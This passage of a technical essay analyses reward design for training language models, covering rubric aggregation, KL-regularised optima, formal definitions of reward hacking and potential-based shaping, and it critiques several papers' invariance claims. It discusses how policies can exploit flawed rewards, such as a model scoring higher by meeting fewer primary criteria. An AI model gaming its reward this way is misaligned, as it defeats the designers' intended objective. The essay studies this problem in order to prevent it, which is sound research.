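The developers explain that the secondary criteria help early in training, when proposals meet few of the primary ones. Once a proposal is nearly complete on the primary criteria, the reward drops the secondary ones so that they can't dilute the signal. But dropping them also removes the points the proposal had earned on them.

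| Primary criteria met | Reward with no secondary criteria met | Reward with all four secondary criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

A proposal that meets all five primary criteria earns 5, while one that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria earns 7, the highest reward available. The highest-reward proposal therefore fails two of the primary criteria the rule was supposed to put first. If a proposal meets three primary criteria and at least two secondary ones, meeting a fourth primary criterion lowers its reward.

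This result is calculated from the printed formula, and the training code could differ. The paper's explanation matches the formula, so the two cases probably weren't swapped by accident. Giving each primary criterion 5 points and each secondary criterion 1 would have produced the intended priority, because meeting one more primary criterion would add more points than meeting all four secondary ones.

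The results don't show whether the model exploited the reversal. After one round of feedback, the trained model's proposals met 3.2 primary criteria on average, compared with 2.7 for the starting model given the same kind of feedback. The average number of secondary criteria met hardly changed. An average near three could mean that the model had learned to stop before the fourth primary criterion, or that the remaining criteria were hard, since every model in the comparison did poorly on risks and feasibility.

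The paper reports how often proposals met each criterion, but not how many primary and secondary criteria each proposal met. Those counts would show whether proposals that met many secondary criteria tended to meet only three primary ones. The run also lasted only 100 training steps, so training may not have reached the maximiser.

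## Checking on paper whether the combined reward has the same optimum

A table of the possible scores is enough to show the reversed priority in *EvoIdeator*, without any training. Designers can check other combined rewards on paper too. For a given prompt, u(y) is the score of response y under the original objective, and r(y) is its combined reward. Responses have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them and at least one has the highest combined reward.

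For the first check, a combined reward r is safe if every response that maximises r also maximises u. Requiring r and u to have exactly the same maximisers is stricter. Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021) require this in *ELLA*, which trains agents to follow instructions using bonuses for subtasks. The bonuses must introduce no new optimal policies and keep all the old ones. A rubric that gives full marks to only one of several optimal answers loses the other optima, but the answer it favours is still optimal.

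### Conditions that keep the best response

A reward r is safe if it rises strictly with the original objective u, meaning r(y) > r(y′) whenever u(y) > u(y′). To prove this, suppose y maximises r but not u. Then some response y′ has a higher u and therefore a higher r, which contradicts the assumption that y maximises r.

The rise has to be strict. If a designer converts the expert's fever scores to pass or fail with a pass mark of 0.8, answers A and C both earn 1. A policy that always writes A then maximises the reward, even though the expert prefers C. The condition is hard to confirm because it covers every pair of responses, but a single pair ranked in the wrong order disproves it, as B and C do under equal weights.

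Some rewards contain the original objective and add other terms, such as a correctness check plus points for style. Write r = u + b, and let δ be the gap between the highest value of u and the next highest. The reward is safe if the largest and smallest values of b differ by less than δ. Take a response y* that is best under u and any response y that isn't. Then

r(y*) − r(y) = [u(y*) − u(y)] + [b(y*) − b(y)] > δ − δ = 0

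because the first bracket is at least δ and the second is greater than −δ. If correctness earns 1 point and three style criteria earn 0.3 each, no wrong answer can beat a correct one. A fourth style criterion at 0.3 removes the guarantee, since a wrong answer could then earn 1.2. The reward may still be safe, though, if some correct answer also meets all four style criteria.

To preserve the whole ranking and not just the top, the added terms must vary by less than the smallest gap between any two different values of u. For the expert's fever scores that gap is 0.2, so adding 0.06 for each of C2, C3 and C4 keeps the order C, A, D, B. If u is continuous, two values can be arbitrarily close, so no fixed bonus is guaranteed to preserve the ranking. The condition also requires a reward that already includes u, but most rubrics are meant to replace u.

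A third condition requires less knowledge of u. A reward is safe if some responses meet every criterion, all of these are best under the original objective, and every other response gets a lower reward. Any response that maximises the reward then meets every criterion and is therefore a best answer. For most aggregations, it is easy to prove that meeting every criterion gives the highest reward.

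### Why different aggregations share their maximisers

The verdicts on a response can be written as a list of ones and zeros, where a prohibition counts as met if the response avoids the fault. If at least one response meets every criterion, then all aggregations that strictly increase in each verdict have the same maximisers, which are the responses that meet every criterion.

The proof starts with the list of scores for a response that misses at least one criterion. Changing the zeros to ones, one at a time, raises the reward at each step and ends with the list for a response with full marks. The original response therefore earns less than a response with full marks. The intermediate lists needn't belong to real responses, because the proof concerns only the formula.

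Requiring all criteria to hold means multiplying the verdicts together. The product is 1 for responses that meet every criterion and 0 for the rest, so it has the same maximisers too, even though it isn't strictly increasing, since going from one criterion met to two can leave the reward at zero. Gates and prerequisite graphs also give full marks to responses that meet every criterion and less to all others, provided every criterion has a positive weight.

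The same is true of rules that multiply verdicts within groups. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes one called ProRubric, which divides a rubric into two to five groups and awards a group's total weight only if the response meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", which cancels the group's credit if it applies to the response. If some response meets every criterion, the grouping alone can't change which responses score highest, but a failure clause can, because it adds a requirement.

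This explains why answer D, which meets all four criteria, kept winning in the fever example. The expert gives it only half marks, so the third condition fails under all of these rules.

The result also reduces the work of checking, because an expert needs to read only the responses with full marks and compare them with the best known answer. If any of them is worse, the reward is unsafe for that prompt. Finding only good ones is weaker evidence that the reward is safe, because the policy may later write a bad response that gets full marks.

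Suppose the designer adopts the stricter C1, which requires the emergency advice to come first, so D fails it. A new answer, E, opens with that advice and then covers temperature, feeding and warning signs in a few lines. The expert gives E 1.0, the same as C. If every other response with full marks is equally good, the revised rubric is safe under all of these rules. C is no longer a maximiser because it lacks two of the minor items, but this does no harm, since E is just as good.

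The proof holds only if at least one response can earn full marks, which may be impossible when criteria conflict. Suppose the rubric also requires an answer of under 40 words, and no answer that short can meet all the other criteria. Under a weighted sum, the weights determine which requirement the best response fails. Under the all-must-hold rule, every response earns zero, so every policy is optimal, including one that always writes the home-care guide. A designer can rule out such a conflict by writing one answer that meets every criterion.

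The proof also assumes yes-or-no verdicts. It extends to grades if some response gets the top grade on every criterion, but some judge scores have no top grade. Fan and colleagues point out that a judge's scores can correctly separate met from unmet criteria, but by different amounts. If positive scores mean "met", a response scoring 3 and 3 meets both criteria and totals 6, while one scoring 9 and −1 misses the second but totals 8. Replacing each score with the judge's probability that the response meets the criterion reduces the problem. Fan and colleagues find that confident probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that their total is nearly a count of the criteria met, though a response may still gain slightly by sounding more convincing.

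### The optimum under a KL penalty

A safe maximiser doesn't settle what happens when training also charges the policy for moving away from the reference model. Recall that the KL-regularised optimum π* is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β), where π₀ is the reference model, and that the objective for any policy π equals

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives this optimum for a policy that can take any form, an assumption that matters for models of limited ability.

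Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y) / π*(y′) = [π₀(y) / π₀(y′)] × exp([r(y) − r(y′)] / β)

Rewards affect the KL-regularised optimum only through their differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to every response leaves the optimum unchanged. The converse also holds. If r and r + b have the same optimum for the same reference model and β, then for any two responses y and y′ that the reference model can write, the ratio of their probabilities must be the same under both rewards. This requires b(y) = b(y′), so the added reward must be constant across those responses. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes the same property of the softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities.

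This is much stricter than the conditions for the maximiser. More generally, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that two rewards can be interchangeable for computing one kind of policy but not another. Rescaling is the simplest example. Halving every reward leaves the best response unchanged but makes the regularised policy more random (*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

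Bonuses for intermediate steps can also change the optimum. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve it only if the bonuses add up to the same total for every finished response. Chu (2026) claims in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a learned bonus preserves the optimum because its terms cancel except at the first and last states. But the last state is the finished response, so its term can differ between responses and shift the optimum.

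In the fever example, suppose the reference model writes A, B and C 30% of the time each and D 10% of the time, and β is 0.25. The original version of C1 applies, so D meets every criterion. Under equal weights, the optimal probability of each response is proportional to its reference probability times exp(4r). These products are 0.82 for A, 6.03 for B, 2.22 for C and 5.46 for D. Dividing them by their total of 14.52 gives the shares in the table.

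| Reward | A | B | C | D | Average expert's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Expert's scores | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Equal weights | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Weights 8, 4, 2, 1 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| All four criteria must hold | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.51 |

Under equal weights, D has the highest reward, but the optimal policy writes B most often because the reference model wrote B three times as often as D. All three rubric rewards in the table are highest for D, but their optimal policies write the home-care guide 42%, 11% and 5% of the time. As β approaches zero, all three policies approach one that always writes D, which has an expert's score of 0.5. Weakening the penalty therefore eventually improves the result under equal weights and worsens it under steep weights.

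Few useful rubrics differ from the original objective by a constant, so a designer may settle for a small shift. If r = u + b, and b varies by at most Δ between responses, then

π_r(y) = π_u(y) × exp(b(y)/β) / (average of exp(b/β) under π_u)

where π_r and π_u are the optimal policies for r and u. The average lies between the smallest and largest values of exp(b/β), so no response's probability changes by more than a factor of exp(Δ/β). With a bonus of 0.06 for each minor criterion on top of the expert's scores, Δ is 0.18 and the factor is 2.05. The share of B actually rises from 1.2% to 2.0%. For a much smaller β the factor becomes too large to be useful, but the policy then concentrates on the maximiser, which the gap condition already protects.

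### When the model cannot write the best answer

If a model can give the best response to every prompt, doing so is optimal unless there is a KL penalty. A real model may not be able to do this, and its best attainable policy is then a mixture of imperfect responses. Two rewards can rank such mixtures differently even if they agree on the best response to each prompt.

The revised fever rubric has E as its maximiser, but suppose a model can't write E reliably and training can give it one of two habits. With the brief habit, it writes C 90% of the time and otherwise explains only how to take a temperature, which the expert scores at zero. With the thorough habit, it always attempts a complete answer, but it identifies the emergency in only 40% of cases. It writes E in those cases and the home-care guide, B, in the other 60%.

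| Scoring rule | Brief habit | Thorough habit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's scores | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Equal weights | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Weights 8, 4, 2, 1 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Equal weights, gate on C1 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| All four criteria must hold | 0 | 0.40 |

Every rule in the table gives E its highest score, so a designer who checked only which answer scores highest would approve all of the rubric rewards. But with equal weights or the all-must-hold rule, the attainable policy with the higher score is the thorough one, which keeps a sick baby at home in only 60% of cases. The all-must-hold rule is strict, but it still doesn't suit a weak model here because it gives no credit to C, an answer the expert considers perfect.

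How the criteria are combined also determines which skill is worth improving. In a weighted sum, meeting a criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* derives a different incentive for a group of criteria that must all be met. If the policy meets the criteria independently, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected reward from a group of weight W is W × p₁ × p₂ × …, so raising one probability increases the expected reward in proportion to the product of the others.

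Suppose a group contains the emergency advice, which the policy gives 40% of the time, and two easy criteria, each of which it meets 90% of the time. Raising the first probability by 0.1 adds 0.081W, while raising either of the others by 0.1 adds 0.036W, so the incentive is strongest for the criterion the policy meets least often. But if the policy meets each criterion only 10% of the time, raising any one of them by 0.1 adds 0.001W, which may be too small to detect in training.

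The calculation treats the criteria as independent, which is an idealisation, since a model that recognises the emergency will probably handle related criteria better too. But it still shows how a new grouping can change the outcome of training without changing the maximiser, which is relevant to the paper's experiments that change only the aggregation. Those experiments use no KL penalty unless stated otherwise, so the KL-regularised optimum can't explain their main results.

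With a KL penalty, the expression β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*) also applies to models that can't represent every policy. The best attainable policy for a prompt is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*). If π* puts most of its probability on answers the model can't write, the closest attainable policy may be quite different from π*.

A model with limited ability may also have to trade off prompts that the maximiser treats separately. Suppose a model can't distinguish two equally common kinds of prompt, so it must give the same advice to both, either emergency or home care. On one kind, emergency advice earns 5 more points out of 20. On the other, home-care advice earns 4 more points out of 8. With raw points, emergency advice is the better policy. If the designer divides each score by the points available, the advantages become 0.25 and 0.5, and home-care advice is better. This division can therefore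 change the best policy the model can manage, even though it never changes the best response to a single prompt.

Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt still doesn't change the optimal policy for a limited model, because it changes every policy's average reward equally. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the optimal policy either, if there is no KL penalty. Any other change needs to be checked against the policies the model can represent.

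### When two rewards can never pull apart

A designer who doesn't know what the model can do might want a reward that agrees with the original objective about every possible pair of policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows how rarely such a reward exists. It calls two rewards hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected total of one reward while lowering that of the other. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the set identically, and a reward is trivial if all the policies earn the same expected total.

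Their first theorem is that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on it are equivalent on it. Roughly, a set is open if, for each policy in it, it also contains all policies with slightly different action probabilities. The theorem assumes finitely many states, all reachable, and finitely many actions, with at least two. The rewards must be Markovian, and the policies must be stationary, meaning that the action probabilities depend only on the current state. The theorem assumes nothing else about how the environment behaves.

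For text, we can treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. Equivalence then means that the combined reward equals a × u plus an amount that depends only on the prompt, with the same positive a for every prompt. To see why for one prompt, we can shift a little probability between responses. This changes each reward's expected value by the sum, over all responses, of the change in probability times the reward. Unless one reward is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, some shift raises one expected value and lowers the other.

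*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem again with a similar argument that also covers many-step problems. The proof compares the directions in which the two rewards' expected totals increase fastest at each policy. If the directions differ at some policy, some small step from it improves one total and worsens the other. If they are the same at every policy where both exist, the rewards rank all policies the same way, though this takes much more work to prove.

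A reward can be hackable even if it ranks single responses correctly. With the original C1, steep weights and a cap on late emergency advice, the fever rubric reproduced the expert's order, giving C 0.80, D 0.50 and B 0.47. But a policy that writes C 30% of the time and B 70% of the time earns a higher rubric reward than one that always writes D (0.57 against 0.50) and a lower expert's score (0.30 against 0.50). This happens because the rubric scores B almost as high as D, while the expert scores it much lower.

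A partial rubric, which leaves out something that affects the original objective, is hackable on the set of all policies unless the missing part is constant for each prompt or happens to rise and fall in proportion to the rest. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A reward for the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that omissions are acceptable when everything omitted matters less in total than any one thing included.

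The protection disappears when the robot can randomise. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen is worth 1 to its owner but earns nothing under the reward for the attic and bedroom. A robot that cleans only the attic, on half of the days, is worth less (0.5) but earns more (0.5). Skalse and colleagues prove that the theorem still applies if we exclude such haphazard policies and consider only those within any fixed distance of the maximum reward, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

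Their second theorem guarantees that, for any finite set of policies and any reward, there is another non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to the first but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects the theorem's conditions to require that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) not all lie on one line. If policies differ only in how often they write A instead of B, for instance, any two non-trivial rewards rank them in either the same order or exactly opposite orders. The theorem guarantees only that some unhackable reward exists, so a designer's own rubric may not be one.

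Strictly speaking, neither theorem settles the case of a real language model. It has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so the policies it can attain contain no open set. If the parameters can vary continuously, there are infinitely many such policies. For infinite sets without an open subset, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows a non-equivalent unhackable reward and one that doesn't. Relying on this gap would be unwise, because even in the fever model with only two habits, equal weights rank them in the wrong order.

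Calling a reward hackable is also a weak criticism. The capped fever rubric is hackable but has the right maximiser. A reward counts as hackable if it reverses the order of just two policies, however slightly, even if training never reaches either. The definition also treats the two rewards symmetrically, so it includes cases where excellent behaviour earns little reward. Skalse and colleagues consider these much less worrying because training is unlikely to find such behaviour. They stress that hackable rewards don't necessarily lead to hacking, and recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

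*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), by Laidlaw and colleagues, gives a less strict definition. It covers only rewards that correlate positively with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Such a reward is hackable if its optimal policy does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. With the reference probabilities used above, the equally weighted fever rubric has a correlation of −0.64 with the expert's scores, so it wouldn't qualify as a reasonable target. The steep weights have a correlation of 0.54, but their maximiser, D, scores 0.50 with the expert, below the reference model's 0.59, so they are hackable by this definition. Their KL-regularised optimum at β = 0.25 scores 0.70, so a designer who reaches it would still get a better policy than the reference model.

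Skalse and colleagues also suggest ignoring reversals that reduce the true reward by less than some tolerance. For a reward of the form r = u + b, where u is the true reward, this reduction has a simple bound. If policy π scores higher than π′ under r, then any shortfall of π under u is less than its advantage under b, which is at most Δ. The bonuses of 0.06 per minor criterion therefore can't cause a reversal that reduces u by 0.18 or more, whatever the model's abilities. For an ordinary rubric, Δ is unknown, but having an expert score a sample of responses gives a lower limit. With equal weights, the four fever answers alone give a lower limit of 1.3, which is more than the whole range of the expert's scale.

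## Rewarding intermediate steps without changing the optimum

An agent may spend hours searching, reading and writing before anyone can score its finished report. It then has to learn about thousands of steps from a single score, and if every attempt scores zero, it learns nothing. Designers therefore often add rewards for progress along the way. Most such rewards can change which response is best, but potential-based shaping does not, as long as the designer treats the end of the response correctly.

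### Giving back what each step earned

Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles. It received a reward for moving towards its goal and no penalty for moving away, so circling earned more reward than reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the extra reward. Their remedy starts with a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number, usually a guess at how promising the state is. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, including any results from its tools. A step from state s to state s′ earns the extra reward

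F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the extra reward is the change in potential. A bicycle that circles back to its starting point then earns no extra reward overall, because the decreases in potential along the way cancel the increases.

By the theorem, adding F to the original reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any other added reward may lead to a worse policy in some environment unless the designer knows more about how the environment behaves. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the converse to cases where the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about the environment.

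### The proof for a finished response

Suppose a model writes a response in N steps. The prompt is s₀ and the finished response is s_N. Without discounting, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so only Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. If Φ(s_N) is zero for every finished response, each response's total reward changes by −Φ(s₀). This amount is the same for every response to the prompt, so it does not change the ranking of policies or the KL-regularised optimum.

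### Why the final potential must be zero

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that shaping can change the optimal policy when final states have different potentials. In its example, the starting potential is 0, one final state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, reaching the first state earns 1,000 in total and reaching the second earns 110, so the optimal policy now leads to the worse outcome. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the original totals of 0 and 100.

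Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the extra reward on the last step. That doesn't work, because the sum of the extra rewards then depends on Φ(s_{N−1}), the potential of the state just before the end, which can also differ between episodes.

Without discounting, the final potential can have any value, provided it is the same for every response. With discounting, a final potential of c adds γᴺc to the return, where N is the number of steps. Only c = 0 removes this dependence on length; a positive c, for example, would favour short responses.

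For text, only this condition on the end of the response matters. Each state contains its own history, so a designer can take any set of step-by-step bonuses and define Φ(s) as the total earned so far. Each bonus is then a change in potential, so any set of bonuses fits the formula. The best response is guaranteed to stay the same only if every response to the prompt ends with the same total. If one response earns more than another, some original objective that narrowly prefers the second will have a different best response once the bonuses are added.

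A rubric score given as a reward for the finished response fails this test. Its potential is zero until the end and then equals the score, so the extra reward is the same for all responses only if they all get the same score, in which case the rubric provides no training signal. Such a reward may still leave the optimal policy unchanged, but a designer has to show this using the conditions for whole-response rewards in the previous section.

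### A research task in three stages

Suppose a user attaches a dataset and asks an agent a question about it. The reward designer expects the agent to collect sources, tabulate their findings and then write a report, which an expert scores from 0 to 1. To encourage progress, the designer adds 0.3 to the reward for completing each of the first two stages.

In one run, the model completes all three stages, but the outside sources distract it from the dataset and its report scores 0.7. In a second run, it reads the dataset, writes the report immediately and scores 1.0. In a third, it collects and tabulates sources but submits an empty report.

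The designer can let the agent keep the two bonuses, or instead set a potential that is 0 at the start, 0.3 after the first stage, 0.6 after the second, and 0 once the run ends.

| Run | Report score | Total with bonuses kept | Extra reward at each stage, with potentials | Total with potentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three stages | 0.7 | 1.3 | +0.3, +0.3, −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Straight to the report | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 |
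| Empty report | 0 | 0.6 | +0.3, +0.3, −0.6 | 0 |

If the agent keeps the bonuses, the detour earns more than the best report. Potentials still give the agent feedback on its progress after each stage, but the last step subtracts the 0.6, so the totals equal the report scores. Smaller bonuses of 0.1 per stage would also have worked in this case. The detour would earn 0.9, and the best report would still win because the bonuses would vary by less than the gap of 0.3 between the two best reports.

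The potential has to return to zero whenever a run ends, including when it reaches a limit on length or time. Suppose the trainer resets it only when the agent submits a report, and the agent's reports never score above 0.5. After the first two stages, submitting earns at most 0.5 in total, while searching until the limit earns 0.6, so the agent does best by never submitting a report.

Agents also learn better with some potentials than with others. The potential above rewards the detour first and corrects for it later. Suppose collecting sources uses up so much of the agent's budget that the best report it can still write scores 0.7. If the potential equals the best score still attainable, it falls from 1.0 to 0.7 when the agent starts the detour, so the agent immediately receives a penalty of 0.3. Designers rarely know the best attainable score, but a rubric applied to the work so far could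 provide an estimate.

The size of the potential also affects learning. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, keep it below 0.9 when success is worth 1, so that reaching the goal still brings a positive reward even though the potential drops to zero there. In the research task, a potential of 0.8 after the second stage would make the last step of the first run worth 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1. The total would still be right, but a learner that hasn't yet learned which steps produced the earlier gains might avoid finishing.

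Potential-based shaping doesn't help a trainer that uses only the total reward for each response, as standard GRPO does. Shaping done correctly adds the same amount to every response in the group, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's average. Potentials can make a difference only if the trainer assigns credit to individual steps.

### A potential based on remaining length

In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to estimate how much of a response remains. At each token, it predicts a value between −1 and 0 that rises towards 0 as the end approaches. In an appendix, they propose freezing this model and using its prediction as a potential, set to zero at the end of the text. A token that brings the end closer would then tend to earn a positive reward, and one that begins a long digression would tend to earn a negative one.

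This proposal passes the test. Without discounting, if the potential at the prompt is −0.8, the shaping adds 0.8 to the total reward of every finished response, whether it has 100 tokens or 1,000, so it can't make shorter answers optimal. Zhang, Yang and colleagues treat favoring shorter answers as a separate use of their model, in which the designer adds a length term to the objective and accepts that the optimum will change.

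They also require the same discount factor in the shaping and in the rest of the training. Ignoring this would have an odd effect. If the designer adds up rewards without discounting but keeps a γ below 1 in the shaping formula, the extra rewards total

−Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ) × (sum of the potentials between the prompt and the end)

These potentials are negative, so every further token raises the total, and a signal meant to encourage progress towards the end would reward rambling. With γ at 0.999 and an average potential of −0.5, another 1,000 tokens would earn an extra 0.5.

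The team hasn't trained a model by reinforcement learning with this potential, so whether it speeds up learning is unknown.

### A claim of invariance that fails at the last step

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, want to reward good reasoning as well as correct answers. They train a second model to score the reasoning that precedes an answer, using only examples whose answers are correct. The combined reward is

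r = v × (1 − α + α × q)

Here v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the reasoning score mapped to a value between 0 and 1, and α is 0.2 in the main experiments. The reward is 0 for a wrong answer and between 0.8 and 1 for a correct one. The paper states as a theorem that this reward has the same optimal policies as a reward for correctness alone.

The combined reward doesn't preserve the whole set of optimal policies. Suppose two responses are both correct, with reasoning scores of 0.9 and 0.3. Correctness alone gives each a reward of 1, so a policy that always writes the second is optimal. The combined reward gives them 0.98 and 0.86, so that policy is no longer optimal.

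The proof by Zhang, Li and colleagues goes wrong at the end of the response. They use the reasoning score as a potential and add up the steps, much as above. They set the score of the bare prompt to zero, so the sum reduces to the score of the finished response, which is the final potential. The proof then uses an equation linking the value of each state to the value of the next, and treats the finished response like any other state. But nothing follows a finished response, so its value is zero, and the equation holds at the last step only if the final potential is also zero. Chu's proof for a learned bonus has the same gap.

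Their potential also depends on whether the answer is correct, which the unfinished text doesn't determine. It therefore doesn't meet the theorem's requirement that the potential be a function of the current state.

If a model can answer every prompt correctly, any policy that maximises the combined reward still does so, because even the worst-reasoned correct answer earns 0.8. The reward is therefore safe in the sense of the previous section, though it discards some of the original optima. There is no such guarantee for a model that can't answer every prompt correctly. A policy that is right 90% of the time with an average reasoning score of 0.2 earns 0.76, while one that is right 85% of the time with a score of 0.9 earns 0.83.

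In practice, training with the combined reward gave higher accuracy than training with the answer check alone. The table shows average accuracy for each on five general reasoning benchmarks and five mathematical ones.

| Model | General, answer check | General, combined | Maths, answer check | Maths, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.3 | 19.4 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.9 | 31.1 | 44.0 | 46.0 |
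| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.9 | 31.8 | 20.4 | 24.2 |

These gains are good evidence that the reasoning score is useful, but not that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If anything, they suggest the opposite, because the team trains with GRPO on whole responses, where a correctly cancelled potential would have no effect. The paper's explanation is that the score differs between correct responses, which is a deliberate change to the objective.

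### Bonuses with no guarantee

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, are more cautious about their own method, in which a language model writes reward code for simulated robots and agents in small grid worlds. They say these rewards are not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Letting an agent collect a milestone bonus only once prevents it from earning the same bonus repeatedly, but they note that the bonus can still change which course of action is best. A bonus given at every step is riskier, since the agent may earn more by delaying the end of the episode.

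Their results show why designers use such bonuses anyway. On a task where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, success rose from 2.3% without extra rewards to 97.6% with generated rewards the system had revised after short trial runs. But on a task where the agent must cross a gap in lava, rewards generated in a single attempt lowered average success from 64.4% to 38.2%, although results varied widely between runs.

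### When the potential changes during training

A potential based on a rubric may change while the policy learns, because the designers update the judge or revise the criteria. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that the guarantee survives if the extra reward uses each state's potential at the time of the visit:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent reached s and s′. The number added on arrival is then the same number that the next step subtracts, so the intermediate terms cancel as before. Their proof sums over an endless sequence of steps. For a response that ends, the final potential must still be zero.

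In the research task, suppose the judge scores the collected sources 0.3, then after an update scores the same sources 0.5. If the next step subtracts 0.5, every run that collected sources loses 0.2, while runs that went straight to the report lose nothing. The trainer can avoid this by storing the original 0.3 and subtracting that. Müller and Kudenko instead recompute the extra rewards of all stored steps whenever they update the potential, so both values in each difference come from the same version.

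Zhang, Yang and colleagues advise freezing the potential because the standard guarantee assumes a fixed one. Freezing it is simpler and removes the risk of mismatched scores, but Devlin and Kudenko's result means it isn't strictly necessary.

### What the theorem leaves open

Two training runs can have the same optimal policy and still produce very different policies after a week of training. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several algorithms that learn a value for each action in each state, adding a shaping reward based on a fixed potential has the same effect as starting the learner with different initial estimates. The potential can therefore speed up or slow down learning, depending on how good those estimates are. GRPO keeps no such estimates, so for language models trained with it this is only an analogy.

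Müller and Kudenko argue that an inaccurate potential only reduces the gain in learning speed and doesn't risk a worse policy. That is true of the optimal policy, but a training run with a fixed budget can stop well short of it. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney turned written instructions into a potential for the video game Montezuma's Revenge (*Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). They report a proof that the original optimal policy stays optimal. After 500,000 steps, agents with the instructions had completed the task an average of 1,529 times, compared with 903 for agents without them. Learning was significantly faster on 11 of the 15 tasks, but significantly slower on one.

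Shaping also can't make the optimal policy favor something that the final reward doesn't. Suppose the final reward is the equally weighted fever rubric, and a designer adds a potential that is high whenever the emergency advice has appeared in the opening sentences. A model that learns from individual steps may write that advice early for a while. But shaping subtracts any bonus from the potential by the end of the response, so answer D, which leaves the advice until the end, still has the highest total. To make early advice optimal, the designer has to change the reward for the finished answer.

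## How the training algorithm changes the weights

The training algorithm changes how much each criterion counts. When it rescales each response's score against the rest of its group, a criterion can count for several times the weight the designer gave it, or for nothing. This is in addition to any effect the KL penalty has on the optimum.

### Standardising the total or each component

Suppose the policy writes G responses to a prompt, and response i scores rᵢₖ on component k. A component can be a single criterion or a separate reward, such as one for length, and the designer has declared a weight wₖ for each. GRPO adds up the weighted scores and then standardises the total within the group:

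Rᵢ = Σ wₖrᵢₖ

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Aᵢ, the response's advantage, sets how strongly training raises or lowers the response's probability.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the two steps. Their method standardises each component separately and then adds up the results:

uᵢ = Σ wₖ(rᵢₖ − mean of rₖ) / σₖ

Here σₖ is the standard deviation of component k within the group. If all the responses tie on a component, that component contributes zero. GDPO then standardises u over the whole batch of prompts, which changes its scale but not the order of responses.

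Collecting the terms in rᵢₖ gives

uᵢ = Σ (wₖ/σₖ)rᵢₖ − a constant for the group

so GDPO trains the policy as if each component had the weight wₖ/σₖ. This effective weight is the declared weight divided by the spread. GRPO divides every component by the same number, so the ratios between the weights don't change. Within a group, GRPO therefore always ranks responses as the declared reward does, and GDPO may not.

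For a yes-or-no criterion with a declared weight of 1 and a group of 16 responses, the criterion's effective weight under GDPO depends only on how many of the responses meet it.

| Responses that meet it | Spread | Effective weight |
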